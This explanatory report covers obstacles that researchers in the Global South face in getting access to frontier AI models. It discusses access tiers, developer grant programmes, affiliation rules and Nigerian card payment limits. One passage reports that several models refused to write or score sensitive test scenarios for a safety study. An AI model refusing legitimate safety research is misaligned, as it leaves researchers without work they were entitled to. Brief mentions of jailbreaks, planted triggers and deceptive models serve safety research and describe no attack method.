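# Barriers to frontier AI model access for researchers in the Global South and other non-Western countries

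## What researchers need access to and who grants it

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. Most run only on their developers' servers, so outside researchers have to use them through a service the developer controls, on the developer's terms. This includes safety researchers, who test whether a model will help with a crime, give dangerous advice or leak private data. The terms suit some researchers better than others, and those in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) and in other countries outside North America and Western Europe face obstacles that researchers in California mostly do not.

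A university group that already has an internet connection, trained staff and a research question needs an account, a budget and sometimes discretionary help from the developer. These needs are narrower than the problem of unequal access to AI in general. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024), an Oxford white paper, addresses that broader problem for the "Global AI Majority", meaning the people of Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe, who have little part in building or governing the technology. Among the barriers it examines are scarce computing and connectivity, the concentration of AI development in a few countries, training data centred on English, and an uneven spread of skilled people. For the near term, it recommends measures for whole economies, including better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education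 and stronger regional bodies.

### From an idea in Dhaka to a published result

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), by a team with a member at the University of Dhaka, tested 18 models from nine companies with harmful requests in Bengali and English. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) did similar work in ten African languages. Together, the two studies show what a university team in Dhaka or Nairobi has to do to get access to models.

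1. Decide what counts as harm. Islam and colleagues drew 17 categories from Bangladeshi statutes, the case files of non-governmental organisations and the press. One example is fraud on bKash, a mobile payment service.
2. Obtain ethics approval and recruit native speakers. Azime and colleagues paid their annotators more than the local average daily wage and gave them safety training, since the material included hate speech and self-harm.
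3. Write the prompts. A native speaker in the Bengali project wrote 309 by hand. Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the US developer Anthropic, produced another 570, which native speakers then checked line by line.
4. Get into the models, by paying or by winning a grant.
5. Run the test. In the Bengali project, 879 prompts and 18 models made 15,822 responses.
6. Score the responses. Claude Opus 4.7 served again, this time as an automated judge, a model that scores another model's answers in place of human reviewers. Two native speakers labelled 300 responses to check it.
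7. Publish, and settle who may see the harmful answers.

The team needs a capable model at three of these steps (writing, testing and scoring), and a developer's rules can block the work at each. Azime and colleagues found that the safety mechanisms they had set out to study sometimes prevented several models from writing scenarios on sensitive topics, which is partly why they chose xAI's Grok 3. Some of the models they tried as judges also refused to score the material.

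Papers like these can show what teams had to do to get access, but very little about how many others the requirements stopped, because a team that gives up at step 4 usually doesn't publish a paper.

### The levels of access, from free chat to model internals

The free chat product has the fewest requirements for access. Anyone in a supported country (one where the developer officially offers its service) can usually sign up in minutes. The developer grants access by a general rule, without reviewing individuals. Free chat is well suited to one kind of test, which is whether an ordinary user who types a given request gets a harmful reply. This matters because the public uses the model in this form, with the developer's own instructions and filters. But collecting 15,822 replies by hand, at a minute each, would take about 264 hours, and message limits and unannounced updates during that time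 would undermine the comparison.

A paid API lets researchers send prompts from a program instead of typing them, and the developer bills for each use. A team can keep the settings constant, repeat a run and compare refusal rates across languages and models. Access depends mostly on having a payment accepted. Some researchers go through a reseller. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) used OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models in one place, to reach five of the six general-purpose models in *BanglaShield*, their Bengali study.

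Three limits remain. The first is cost, which led Azime and colleagues to use only one version of the instruction for paid models, instead of averaging their classification results over five. The second is that developers decide when to retire models. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven African languages, lost access to Grok 3 and Grok 4 partway through and could report only the results already collected. The third is on what a test can measure. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial model's safeguards can hide what it could do without them, and that rate limits may keep the sample too small for a statistically sound result.

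With donated API credits, which are prepaid allowances for the same interface, the developer pays for access and decides who gets it. Its staff review applications against their own eligibility criteria, often requiring an institutional affiliation. Azime and colleagues received such a grant from Cohere Labs, the research arm of a Canadian developer, for their work with its Aya models. Credits let a team study the same kinds of safety questions as self-funded access does, but more thoroughly, with more languages, more repetitions and a second judge.

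Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. Some developers sell it for some of their models, but it is much less often available without filters on the training data. Fine-tuning can show whether a little extra training removes a model's refusals, which gives a better idea of the worst harm the model could do if misused. It can also show whether local data would improve a model's weak performance in a local setting. Azime and colleagues tested this on Tiny Aya Earth, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run. Training on examples of good answers and refusals raised its score at telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8% on F1, a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms. The experiment required high-end graphics processors but nobody's approval. The developer of a closed frontier model can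 refuse to let researchers test whether the same data would help that model.

To relax safeguards, the developer switches off the filters around a model or supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. This helps researchers tell whether a model is refusing a request or is unable to fulfil it. The distinction matters more in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or few datasets for training and testing, than in English. Azime and colleagues often saw models fail to assist with a harmful request only because the reply was garbled or irrelevant, which a careless scorer would count as safe behaviour. A helpful-only version would help to settle such cases. If it produces the same gibberish in Wolof, the original model failed because it lacked the ability to help, and a more fluent successor may well comply. The developer chooses who gets this access.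 Anthropic's Mythos 5 is its public model Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), and it went only to selected organisations.

Developers give researchers access to unreleased models by invitation. Only testing before release can still change the decision to release a model, or at least the safeguards it launches with. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic worked with US government agencies, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private security organisations, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. Even invited testers get little time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.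 A week may be enough for a specialist firm with its test suite ready, but it is probably too short for a team that must first find and train native speakers.

Model internals are the hardest to get access to. These include the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, the activity inside its layers, and its parameters. Evaluators with this access can find dormant capabilities and planted triggers that they tend to miss when they can only question the model from outside. They could also check whether a model that answers a harmful request in Bengali detected the harm or missed it, since the two faults would need different fixes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as highly limited at present and says that all outside access depends on the developer's discretion. In theory there is a middle option, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI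 Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, where the evaluator runs analyses on the full system without copying its parameters.

Charnock and colleagues classify access by how much of a model's internals the evaluator can see. Under their scheme, access to a helpful-only model or an unreleased model counts as "black-box" because the evaluator gets only text. A tester can therefore have access that few others get and still see no more of the model's internals than a paying customer. By contrast, a team in Dhaka with no contacts at AI developers can study the internals of an open-weight model if it has the hardware, although its findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

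Developers offer free chat and the paid API to customers, but they choose which partners get privileged access, meaning relaxed safeguards, unreleased models and model internals. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that others often treat the Global South as a market of users rather than an equal partner in making and governing AI, and that many of its countries see themselves the same way. A researcher there who can buy API access but has no way to study a model before release is in a similar position, as a customer rather than a partner.

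### Why developers keep gates at all

Developers have some ordinary reasons to limit access. Free use takes up computing that a customer might have paid for, and somebody has to read the applications. Free credits can be resold, and it is easy to invent a researcher to apply for them. Developers also have to consider misuse. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and they add that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities. They think confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire and similar practices from other industries would likely contain these risks. Their argument relies on analogy, and it is unclear how well it would hold for hundreds of small, unfamiliar university teams.

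The risk of misuse is a strong reason to vet researchers who want access to helpful-only models or model internals. It is a weak reason to vet those who want credits for a released model, since any paying customer can already send the same prompts. Vetting for credits has to be justified by cost and fraud instead. Researchers also restrict access to their own data. Islam and colleagues withhold their 15,822 prompts and responses from general release and ask applicants for a statement of purpose and an institutional affiliation, which they review by hand. An independent researcher in Dhaka with no university affiliation could not meet that requirement either.

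### Three disadvantages behind two labels

"Global South" is a loose label. It covers Bangladesh and Kenya, and by income it also covers China, which has its own frontier developers. "Non-Western" is looser still. It covers every country outside North America and Western Europe, usually excepting Australia and New Zealand, and so adds Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Gulf states and Eastern Europe. Both labels obscure at least three separate causes of disadvantage: low income, a working language other than English, and distance from the developers. Low income matters when access is billed in US dollars, language matters when researchers fill in an application, and distance matters most where access depends on an invitation.

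Kenyan universities teach in English, so a researcher in Nairobi can write the application without trouble but may still be unable to pay for the tests. Japanese universities are comparatively rich, and OpenAI has had an office in Tokyo since 2024, but many Japanese academics apply in a second language. The language under test can be a separate barrier. Japanese has plenty of digital text, but Kiswahili has far less, however good the researcher's English is.

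A state institution's participation in international testing does not close the gap for universities either. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Kiswahili tests to an international exercise documented in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). The tests covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information by models acting as agents. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns against concluding that Kiswahili safety has been dealt with, because the tests did not cover ordinary harmful content or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards). A university team in Nairobi would still have plenty to study in those two areas.

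*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Chesterman and Loy (2026) of the National University of Singapore, describes universities in general as finding it increasingly hard to examine, reproduce or contest proprietary models. Singapore is rich and works in English, so part of the problem seems to come from working at a university rather than a company, and professors in Ohio face it too. Researchers in Bangladesh also lack access to model internals, but this tells us little about Bangladesh unless they are compared with researchers elsewhere who lack the same access.

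Distance is perhaps the easiest of the three to see in the papers. Islam and colleagues include a researcher at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Kabir and colleagues work at one university in Bangladesh, two in Britain and one in the United States. Akinode and colleagues work at Canadian institutions and Microsoft, and had people in Nigeria write the original prompts for part of their benchmark. These affiliations fit the idea that a partner near the developers helps, but they are weak evidence. Academics collaborate across borders for many reasons, and readers can't tell from the affiliations who supplied the access.

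### Where the law shuts people out

Some researchers cannot get access at all, because their country is missing from a developer's list of supported countries or because a government forbids it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department later lifted the controls, and the Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic then began restoring access worldwide. When the law allows a researcher in Dhaka, Nairobi or Tokyo to use a model, access still depends on affiliation, money, English and personal contacts.

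## Affiliation and publication requirements

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run researcher access programmes, which let approved researchers use their models free or at a discount. In late November 2026 they had at least seven between them, only two of which were specifically for safety research. One is OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which gives up to $1,000 of API credits, valid for 12 months (*Researcher Access Program FAQ*). The other, Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, also gives $1,000, and occasionally more (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). Google's nearest equivalent, the Gemini Academic Program, takes applications from all the sciences, but Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists safety evaluation among the areas of particular interest.

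The other four support research more generally. *Expanding support for scientists* describes two from Anthropic, which are API credits called AI for Science and a subscription plan for laboratories. Google offers cloud computing credits under its *Application guidelines*. OpenAI's general programme is ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, and its current terms, set out in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, are the strictest of the seven.

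| Programme | What it gives | Who may apply | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | People affiliated with an academic or other research organisation; nonprofits that do research | Responsible deployment, risks, effects on society |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits | No stated affiliation rule | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic ranks as high priority |
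| Google Gemini Academic Program | API credits (no stated amount) and higher rate limits | Faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions or academic research organisations | Any science |
| Google Cloud research credits | Cloud credits; $1,000 a year for a PhD student | Faculty, postdocs and PhD students at accredited or nonprofit research institutions in listed countries | Any research |
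| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project | Any researcher | Science, until recently mostly biology |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Free standard seats for a year; larger ones at $15 a month | Principal investigators at academic or nonprofit research institutions | Science |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three ChatGPT Plus seats for up to 12 months | Research faculty and postdocs with a recent publication | Seven fields |

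### Institutional affiliation

OpenAI's safety programme has a fairly broad affiliation rule. Applicants need an active tie to an academic institution or another research organisation, and nonprofits can apply if they do research. A PhD student in Nairobi, an analyst at a think tank in Jakarta and a professor in Tokyo could all qualify without a publication. OpenAI's staff then check that the applicant and the institution are real.

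This leaves out people who do research without a research employer. Masakhane, a network that builds datasets and language tools for African languages, relies heavily on volunteers. A member who works at a bank cannot apply, although she may have written half the dataset, while a member who lectures at a university can, even if the lectures are on an unrelated subject. An informal volunteer network has no organisation to name on the form. A network that has registered a nonprofit could apply through it, but would first have to convince OpenAI that the nonprofit does research.

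Nonprofits can run into trouble too, because OpenAI funds their research but not what it calls "operational support". Many of the organisations that know most about local harm do both research and operational work. A nonprofit in Dhaka, for example, might run a helpline for victims of online fraud and keep records of the scams. Those records would be the kind of material that Islam and colleagues used to decide which Bengali requests count as harmful. To get credits, the helpline would have to present part of its work as a research project, which is easier for an organisation that has applied for research grants before.

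Google accepts applications for Gemini credits only from people at a "valid academic institution" or an "academic research organization", so a nonprofit that meets OpenAI's rule could fail Google's. Google's page had the same wording in October 2025 as in a copy made by Tech Dev Notes (2026) in June 2026. For its cloud credits, Google has accepted nonprofit research institutions whose mission is to expand academic research, and universities that are "regionally accredited". This is an American term for universities approved by regional bodies, whereas Kenyan universities have a national regulator. Google presumably accepts the national equivalent in the countries on its list, but applicants have to infer this.

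Google also excludes master's students from the cloud programme, though PhD students may apply. In a department with no doctoral programme, master's students may be the only people with time to run an experiment, so their supervisor would have to apply for them.

The published description of Anthropic's safety programme lists no affiliation requirement. Applicants describe their team and topic. Anthropic advises research programmes with many collaborators to open one account, apply once and share the credits, adding and removing people as they go. This would suit a volunteer network better than anything OpenAI or Google offers. But Anthropic reserves the right to reject an application for any reason, and its reviewers may well find a university address reassuring. Such an unwritten preference would be harder to detect and challenge than a written rule.

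Researchers who have an affiliation can still lose their credits if they change it. OpenAI issues credits to the account and institution named in the application and will not transfer them. For example, a postdoc in Dhaka who received $1,000, spent $300 on a pilot study and then took a job at another university would lose the other $700 and have to submit a new application from her new address. The same rule applies to a postdoc in Boston, but it probably does more harm where research jobs are short project contracts, since people there change employers more often. The harm is greatest where the grant was the project's whole budget for models.

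Anthropic's AI for Science programme has moved in the opposite direction by dropping its affiliation requirement. *Anthropic's AI for Science program* originally invited researchers "attached to a research institution". *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025), a University of British Columbia notice to staff, gave the limit as $20,000 in May 2025. By August 2026 the limit was $50,000 and any researcher could apply. The official rules that Anthropic published that month allow individuals aged 18 or over, who need institutional consent only if they have an employer or university that requires it. The rules also exclude residents of 12 countries and territories, including Myanmar, Sudan and Syria, but legal bars of this kind are outside this subject.

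### Research topics

A researcher who passes the affiliation test also needs a topic that the developer wants to fund. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lists many topics for its safety programme, including misuse, fairness, the effects of AI on different groups of people, and how to improve models' performance in low-resource languages. Another version of the application page invites suggestions for areas not on the list. A study of whether models help people commit fraud on bKash would fit under misuse.

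It is harder to tell whether the same study would qualify at Anthropic. Anthropic restricts its credits to safety and alignment topics "we consider high priority", but its help page does not list those topics. "Alignment" usually refers to whether a model pursues the goals its developers and users intend. A paper on models that deceive their supervisors clearly fits that definition, while a paper on fraud advice in Bengali is about safety in an ordinary sense, and its author can't tell from the help page whether Anthropic would consider the topic high priority. Anthropic also does not explain refusals to individual applicants, so a rejected team wouldn't learn whether its topic was the reason.

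The general science programmes instead restrict applicants by discipline, and are aimed at scientists who use models in their research, such as chemists planning experiments. Computer scientists who study the models themselves may qualify for some programmes, but linguists and sociologists mostly will not. Yet language studies like *AfriGuard* need people who know how a threat or an insult works in Amharic or Hausa.

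### ChatGPT for Academic Researchers

OpenAI launched this programme on 29 July 2026. It offers ChatGPT subscriptions for research on any question in the eligible sciences and is not a safety programme. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* noted that it leaves out a central request from people who study AI, which is access to model weights (the parameters) and training data. It does not include API credits either, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI announces free ChatGPT access for academic researchers*. A team that won a place therefore could not use it to run a test like the Bengali study from a script.

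The programme still matters because it is the largest of the seven and its rules show most clearly whom a developer counts as a researcher. Under the July terms, each successful applicant could invite four collaborators from the same institution, and each seat was roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription. A full team of five therefore received a year's access worth about $12,000 at list price, 12 times the maximum grant in OpenAI's safety programme.

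By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, and it decided to fill the first cohort of 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants, according to an update to its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). If every applicant had been eligible and wanted all five seats, about 15% would have won. The actual odds were probably better, since some applicants must have failed the checks or asked for fewer seats.

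In November OpenAI expanded the programme but made each grant smaller. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants, each with three seats on ChatGPT Plus, a lower subscription tier, for a total of up to 150,000 seats. OpenAI also replaced the lottery, which gave late applicants the same chance as early ones if they applied before the draw, with first come, first served. This change favours people whose university forwards the announcement promptly and whose documents are already in order.

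The November terms require applicants to be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution in a supported country, and to have published research in the past three years in one of seven fields: biological sciences, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, or physics. Linguistics, law, and the social sciences are not on the list.

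OpenAI's term "research faculty" describes a job that many universities do not have. A lecturer at a teaching university may do research in the evenings, with no research duties in the contract and no postdocs in the department. Whether such a lecturer qualifies depends on how OpenAI interprets the term. The University of Oklahoma told its staff in *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that PhD students cannot apply by themselves, though a faculty member can invite them. A doctoral student whose supervisor has no interest in AI therefore has no way to get access. The Claude team plan similarly requires a principal investigator to register before anyone else in the laboratory can join.

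In July, OpenAI defined eligible institutions as recognised, degree-granting colleges or universities with a high level of research activity. Both the degree-granting and research-activity requirements can exclude people who do research. Most undergraduate colleges in India, and the colleges under Bangladesh's National University, prepare students for degrees that a parent university awards. Read literally, the definition excludes computer scientists at these colleges and scientists at national research institutes with no students, because their institutions don't grant degrees.

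OpenAI did not apply the definition literally to everyone. One of the first institutions to get access was the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which awards no degrees. The exception was sensible, since the institute's members clearly do research, but it suggests that an institution's reputation can make up for not meeting the written definition. An institute in Nairobi unknown to OpenAI's staff would be less likely to get the same treatment.

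In its August letter, the University of Oklahoma told applicants that they needed a paper from the past three years on arXiv, bioRxiv or ChemRxiv, which are websites where researchers post papers, usually before peer review (preprints). A lecturer whose only recent paper appeared in her university's own journal would not have qualified, nor would an engineer who published in conference proceedings without first posting a preprint. Physicists could have met the requirement easily because they routinely post preprints.

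It is unclear whether the preprint rule still applies. According to OpenAI's current help page, applicants need only published research in an eligible field, which could include a paper in a local journal. But NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year*, written for the November round, still listed a paper on a platform such as arXiv as a requirement. If OpenAI has dropped the rule, researchers who publish locally would benefit considerably, but they would still need a reviewer or software that can find the journal and read its language.

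The preprint test has some advantages. Posting a preprint is free, while many international journals charge authors a fee. OpenAI's published terms do not mention citation indexes such as Scopus, which leave out many journals from poorer countries. Researchers who learn of the rule early enough can often post an existing manuscript, if the journal allows it. But first-time authors may need an established researcher to endorse them before arXiv will take the paper, so the test is easiest for people whose colleagues already use the site.

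In the July round, applicants signed in with an institutional email address and proved their affiliation through SheerID, a company that checks people's identities for such offers. The New Indian Express also reported a payment card check, even though the offer was free. Under the November terms, researchers must sign in with the exact institutional address on the approved application, and their collaborators need academic addresses too. Some universities give addresses only to permanent staff, or have mail servers so unreliable that lecturers use Gmail for all their work. A lecturer at such a university may have a real post and a real publication but still be unable to open the workspace.

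An email test can also wrongly exclude or deter people because of how their address ends. Google runs a separate scheme of cloud credits for teaching and, in *Get Cloud credits for your students*, asks for an official school address "with a valid edu domain". Addresses ending in .edu belong almost entirely to American institutions. Kenyan universities typically use .ac.ke, and Indian ones often use .ac.in. Google may accept these in practice, but the instruction gives a Kenyan lecturer reason to think they are ineligible.

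A change in November should help researchers in poorer countries. In July, all collaborators had to work at the applicant's institution. Now they can come from another academic institution, so an eligible computer scientist can include a colleague from a college that would not qualify. But the colleague still has to know an eligible applicant with a spare seat.

Researchers in Japan or Singapore should have little trouble with most of these tests, because their leading universities have research posts, working email and staff who publish internationally. An independent researcher in Ohio fails nearly all of them. Passing therefore depends both on how a country organises research and on the researcher's position within that system. The rules probably exclude a larger share of researchers in Bangladesh or Kenya than in Japan, because more of the research there happens outside well-funded research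 universities. The size of that difference is uncertain and cannot be determined from the wording of the rules.

### Reasons for the rules

The rules exist partly to prevent fraud. OpenAI gives this as its reason for confirming that an applicant's institution is legitimate. An address at a real university is harder to fake than a research proposal, which a language model can write convincingly.

The number of applications is an even better reason for these requirements. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands in a single week. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 applications would take 500 hours to read, which is a week's work for about 12 people. OpenAI received its 13,000 applications for ChatGPT seats in under two weeks. Automatic checks of email addresses and job titles let a small staff handle this many applications, and the money saved on reviewers can in principle pay for more grants.

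Accountability is a weaker argument for requiring affiliation. A university can require ethics approval and discipline a researcher who misuses a model, which matters when the work involves thousands of requests for help with crimes. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety programmes both hold researchers to the ordinary usage policy, and either company can suspend an account whether or not the researcher has a university affiliation. Neither programme's published description includes a role for the university in supervising the work, so the affiliation rule mostly serves to confirm that an applicant is a real person with a job.

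Anthropic's AI for Science offers up to $50,000 and is open to any researcher, while OpenAI's $1,000 grant requires an affiliation, and three ChatGPT Plus seats also require a research post and a recent publication. The cost of fraud therefore can't fully explain the rules. The difference is likely due to how applications are reviewed. Anthropic evaluates applicants' answers and adds a biosecurity assessment, so it can judge a project on its merits. OpenAI has to rely on facts that a computer can check because its programme has tens of thousands of grants.

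That explanation justifies some automatic test for a mass programme, but not accepting only one kind of proof. Someone without a university address might have a published dataset, a paper at an international workshop or a letter from a registered nonprofit, and a developer could have a person review those cases. This would be most practical in the safety programmes, where the topic already rules out most of the scientists who want a free assistant. It would mean more work for reviewers and probably let in some fraud, but at $1,000 a grant, a developer could afford an occasional mistake.

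OpenAI partly recognises the problem. It says it is "especially interested" in applicants with limited financial and institutional resources, and it encourages early-stage researchers to apply to its safety programme. If reviewers act on this, it could considerably help a PhD student at a poor university in Dhaka. Researchers with no institution have the fewest institutional resources, but the preference does not help them because they fail the eligibility test.

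### Acceptances by country

None of the three companies gives acceptances by country in its published description of these programmes. OpenAI has come closest. NDTV reported from the company's November announcement that around 20,000 researchers from 33 countries had joined ChatGPT for Academic Researchers since July. That is about one country in six, but the figures don't show how many researchers were in each country, and most could work in the United States.

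The November announcement also included a world map of sign-ups to the waiting list, by the estimated country of the applicant's institution. Sign-ups indicate interest, and some applicants will turn out to be ineligible, but the map shows that OpenAI can sort its applicants by country.

In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI offers 12 months of free ChatGPT Plus to researchers in India*, OpenAI's head of education for the region says that Indian institutions have shown one of the highest levels of interest in the programme. He does not say how many Indian researchers got in, so this interest is little evidence of access. OpenAI opens applications in India on 30 November, a week after the global round on 23 November. It is unclear from the announcements whether India has its own share of the 50,000 grants. If it doesn't, Indian researchers will be competing for first-come, first-served grants with people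 who could apply a week earlier.

Without better figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether OpenAI's preference for applicants with few resources changes who receives credits. A low number of grants in Kenya could mean that few Kenyans applied, that many failed the affiliation check, or that reviewers turned down eligible proposals. Publicity would help if few people applied, a broader affiliation rule if many were ineligible, and a different review process if eligible proposals were rejected. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to publish how many applications it received, how many passed the eligibility checks and how many it accepted, by country, or by region where small country totals might identify individuals.

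## Paying for model use

Researchers who don't qualify for a grant can still buy API access like any other customer. They don't need a university address or a publication, but they do have to pay, usually by card and in US dollars. The payment may fail, especially where banks are short of dollars. Even if it goes through, researchers may run out of money before they finish testing, and this happens sooner when they test in languages that models process inefficiently.

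### From the card to the account

Suppose a lecturer in Lagos wants to buy $20 of API credits with the debit card for her naira account. She enters the card's details on the developer's billing page. A payment processor, which handles card payments for online sellers, checks the request for signs of fraud. If it finds none, it sends the request through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The bank then approves or declines the payment. If the bank approves it, the developer adds the credits to her account.

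The issuing bank has the most reasons to decline a payment. It checks the customer's balance and may ask her to confirm the payment with a one-time code or in the bank's app. When she pays a dollar price online, the bank takes naira from her account at the current exchange rate, as TechCabal's *Nigerian banks cut dollar spending limit for naira debit cards* explains. But the seller must receive dollars, so a bank that is short of them may cap or stop such payments even if she has enough naira.

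According to OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?*, customers cannot buy API credits with prepaid cards and must use a card issued by a bank in a supported country. OpenAI also advises customers to turn off VPNs (services that hide a user's location) if the confirmation step fails.

It can be hard to find out where a payment failed. OpenAI says that banks don't usually tell it why they declined a card, and suggests asking the bank. But if the processor rejected the payment as suspicious, the request may never have reached the bank. The lecturer could then spend days contacting OpenAI and the bank when neither has a record of the cause.

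### Nigerian cards, 2022 to 2026

Nigerian banks have changed their rules on foreign payments many times. In early 2022, during a shortage of foreign currency, United Bank for Africa (UBA) and Zenith Bank cut the monthly limit on online spending abroad with naira cards from $100 to $20. Zenith also stopped its naira cards from working at foreign cash machines and shop terminals (Karombo, 2022, *Nigerian banks squeeze global online spending as forex shortage continues*).

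Other banks stopped foreign payments altogether. Wema Bank did so in March 2022 and First Bank from 30 September, according to Condia's *Starting Sept. 30, First Bank will suspend int'l transactions* (2022). The central bank had said it would stop selling foreign exchange to banks by the end of the year. Guaranty Trust Bank (GTBank) followed in December, and Zenith ended all international use of its naira cards on 9 January 2023.

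Many Nigerian researchers lost their usual way of paying just as outside researchers in other countries began to test OpenAI's new language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March.

Banks offered alternatives. Zenith told customers to visit a branch and ask for a debit or prepaid card in dollars, pounds or euros, according to TheCable's *Zenith Bank suspends int'l transactions on naira cards Jan 9*. OpenAI's current rules don't allow prepaid cards to be used for API credits. A debit card could work, but the cardholder would need dollars to fund it, and few lecturers are paid in dollars.

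Many Nigerians turned instead to virtual dollar cards, which customers get through a phone app and load with money. They receive a card number but no physical card. In 2022, however, Nairametrics reported that Flutterwave, Eversend and other fintech companies had stopped virtual card services for international payments. By January 2023, Techpoint Africa's *These virtual dollar cards can help you pay for international transactions* listed seven providers, including Eversend. Most of the cards were cheap. Eversend charged $1 a month, and Geegpay charged $2 for a card. But Geegpay also asked for proof of identity and address and details of the customer's job and employer, which would suit a freelancer with a foreign client better than a doctoral student.

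In *I am unable to make payments for Open AI API in Nigeria*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported being unable to pay for over three weeks. An Eversend virtual card had worked for a ChatGPT subscription but not for the API. Another user's cards all failed, including a UBA dollar card, and a third user concluded that OpenAI did not want Nigerians using its API. A fourth then paid with a Geegpay card without trouble.

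OpenAI's rule on prepaid cards may explain the first case, because it covers API credits and customers load virtual cards in advance, much like prepaid ones. The rule doesn't explain why the Geegpay card worked. The posts are good evidence that some API payments failed even on dollar cards, but they can't show how often, because they are few and undated, and people whose payments succeed have little reason to post.

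Naira cards started to work abroad again in mid-2025. MyJoyOnline reported that GTBank set a limit of $1,000 a quarter, including cash withdrawals and online purchases. According to TechCabal's *Nigerian bank cards now work for global payments*, most cards were more reliable by March 2026 than in 2022, though customers still ran into monthly limits. The article promotes a dollar card from Chipper, which competes with the banks, so its complaints about bank cards are somewhat suspect. Its claim that bank cards had improved is more credible because it doesn't help sell Chipper's card.

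The banks' limits are better evidence of the recovery. Leadership's *FirstBank, Zenith Bank, GTB Raise Dollar Limits on Naira Cards* gave GTBank's quarterly limit as $6,000 in May 2026, $20,000 in August and $40,000 in September, when First Bank allowed $10,000 a quarter and Zenith $50,000 a year. Press reports do not always agree. Ibemere's *Nigerian Banks Increase International Card Spending Limits* gave Stanbic IBTC's limit as $100 a month in August. A month later, Ibemere's *Banks Increase International Card Limits As Nigeria's Reserves Climb to $54bn* gave it as $8,000 a quarter, up from less than $5,000.

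A limit of $10,000 a quarter would cover nearly any university project described so far, but the limits depend on the supply of dollars. Ibemere links the increases to foreign reserves of $54.08 billion, the most since 2008, and banks could lower the limits again if reserves fell. That risk matters most for studies that repeat the same test on each new model over several years.

Banks outside Nigeria could also decline payments if they ran short of dollars or if the central bank capped spending abroad. But each country has its own rules, so the Nigerian dates and amounts are weak evidence of how often cards fail in, for example, Bangladesh. Japanese researchers are unlikely to have this problem, because Japanese banks are not short of dollars.

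### Why free credits may still require a card

Researchers with a grant of API credits may be able to run a small test without a payment card, but they can still need one for larger work. New accounts start with low rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. OpenAI requires grantees on its free tier to register a valid payment method before they can get higher limits. It places a temporary $5 hold on the card to verify it, and deducts the cost of use from the credits.

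A card hold needs the issuing bank's approval, just as a purchase does, so a bank that has suspended dollar payments can decline even a $5 hold. In January 2023, a Nigerian whose only card was a naira card from Zenith Bank could have had $1,000 in credits but no way to raise the limits on using them.

Rate limits matter more for larger tests. If an account could send three requests a minute, 879 prompts would take about five hours, which is manageable. But 10,000 prompts would take 56 hours, and running each prompt five times would take more than 11 days without interruption. Power cuts and unreliable connections would add to that time.

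Credits also work only with the models of the company that gave them. Islam and colleagues tested models from nine companies in their Bengali study. A team with an OpenAI grant would need a working card, or more grants, to use models from the other eight. Buying access through a reseller such as OpenRouter means fewer payments have to go through, but the team must still be able to pay the reseller.

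### Why some languages need more tokens

Developers bill by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until it has a vocabulary of, say, 200,000 tokens.

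If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that rarely appear in it stay split into several. Some scripts make this worse, because the standard encoding stores an English letter in one byte and a Bengali or Amharic character in three. In the worst cases, the tokenizer has so few merged tokens for a script that it uses several tokens for a single character.

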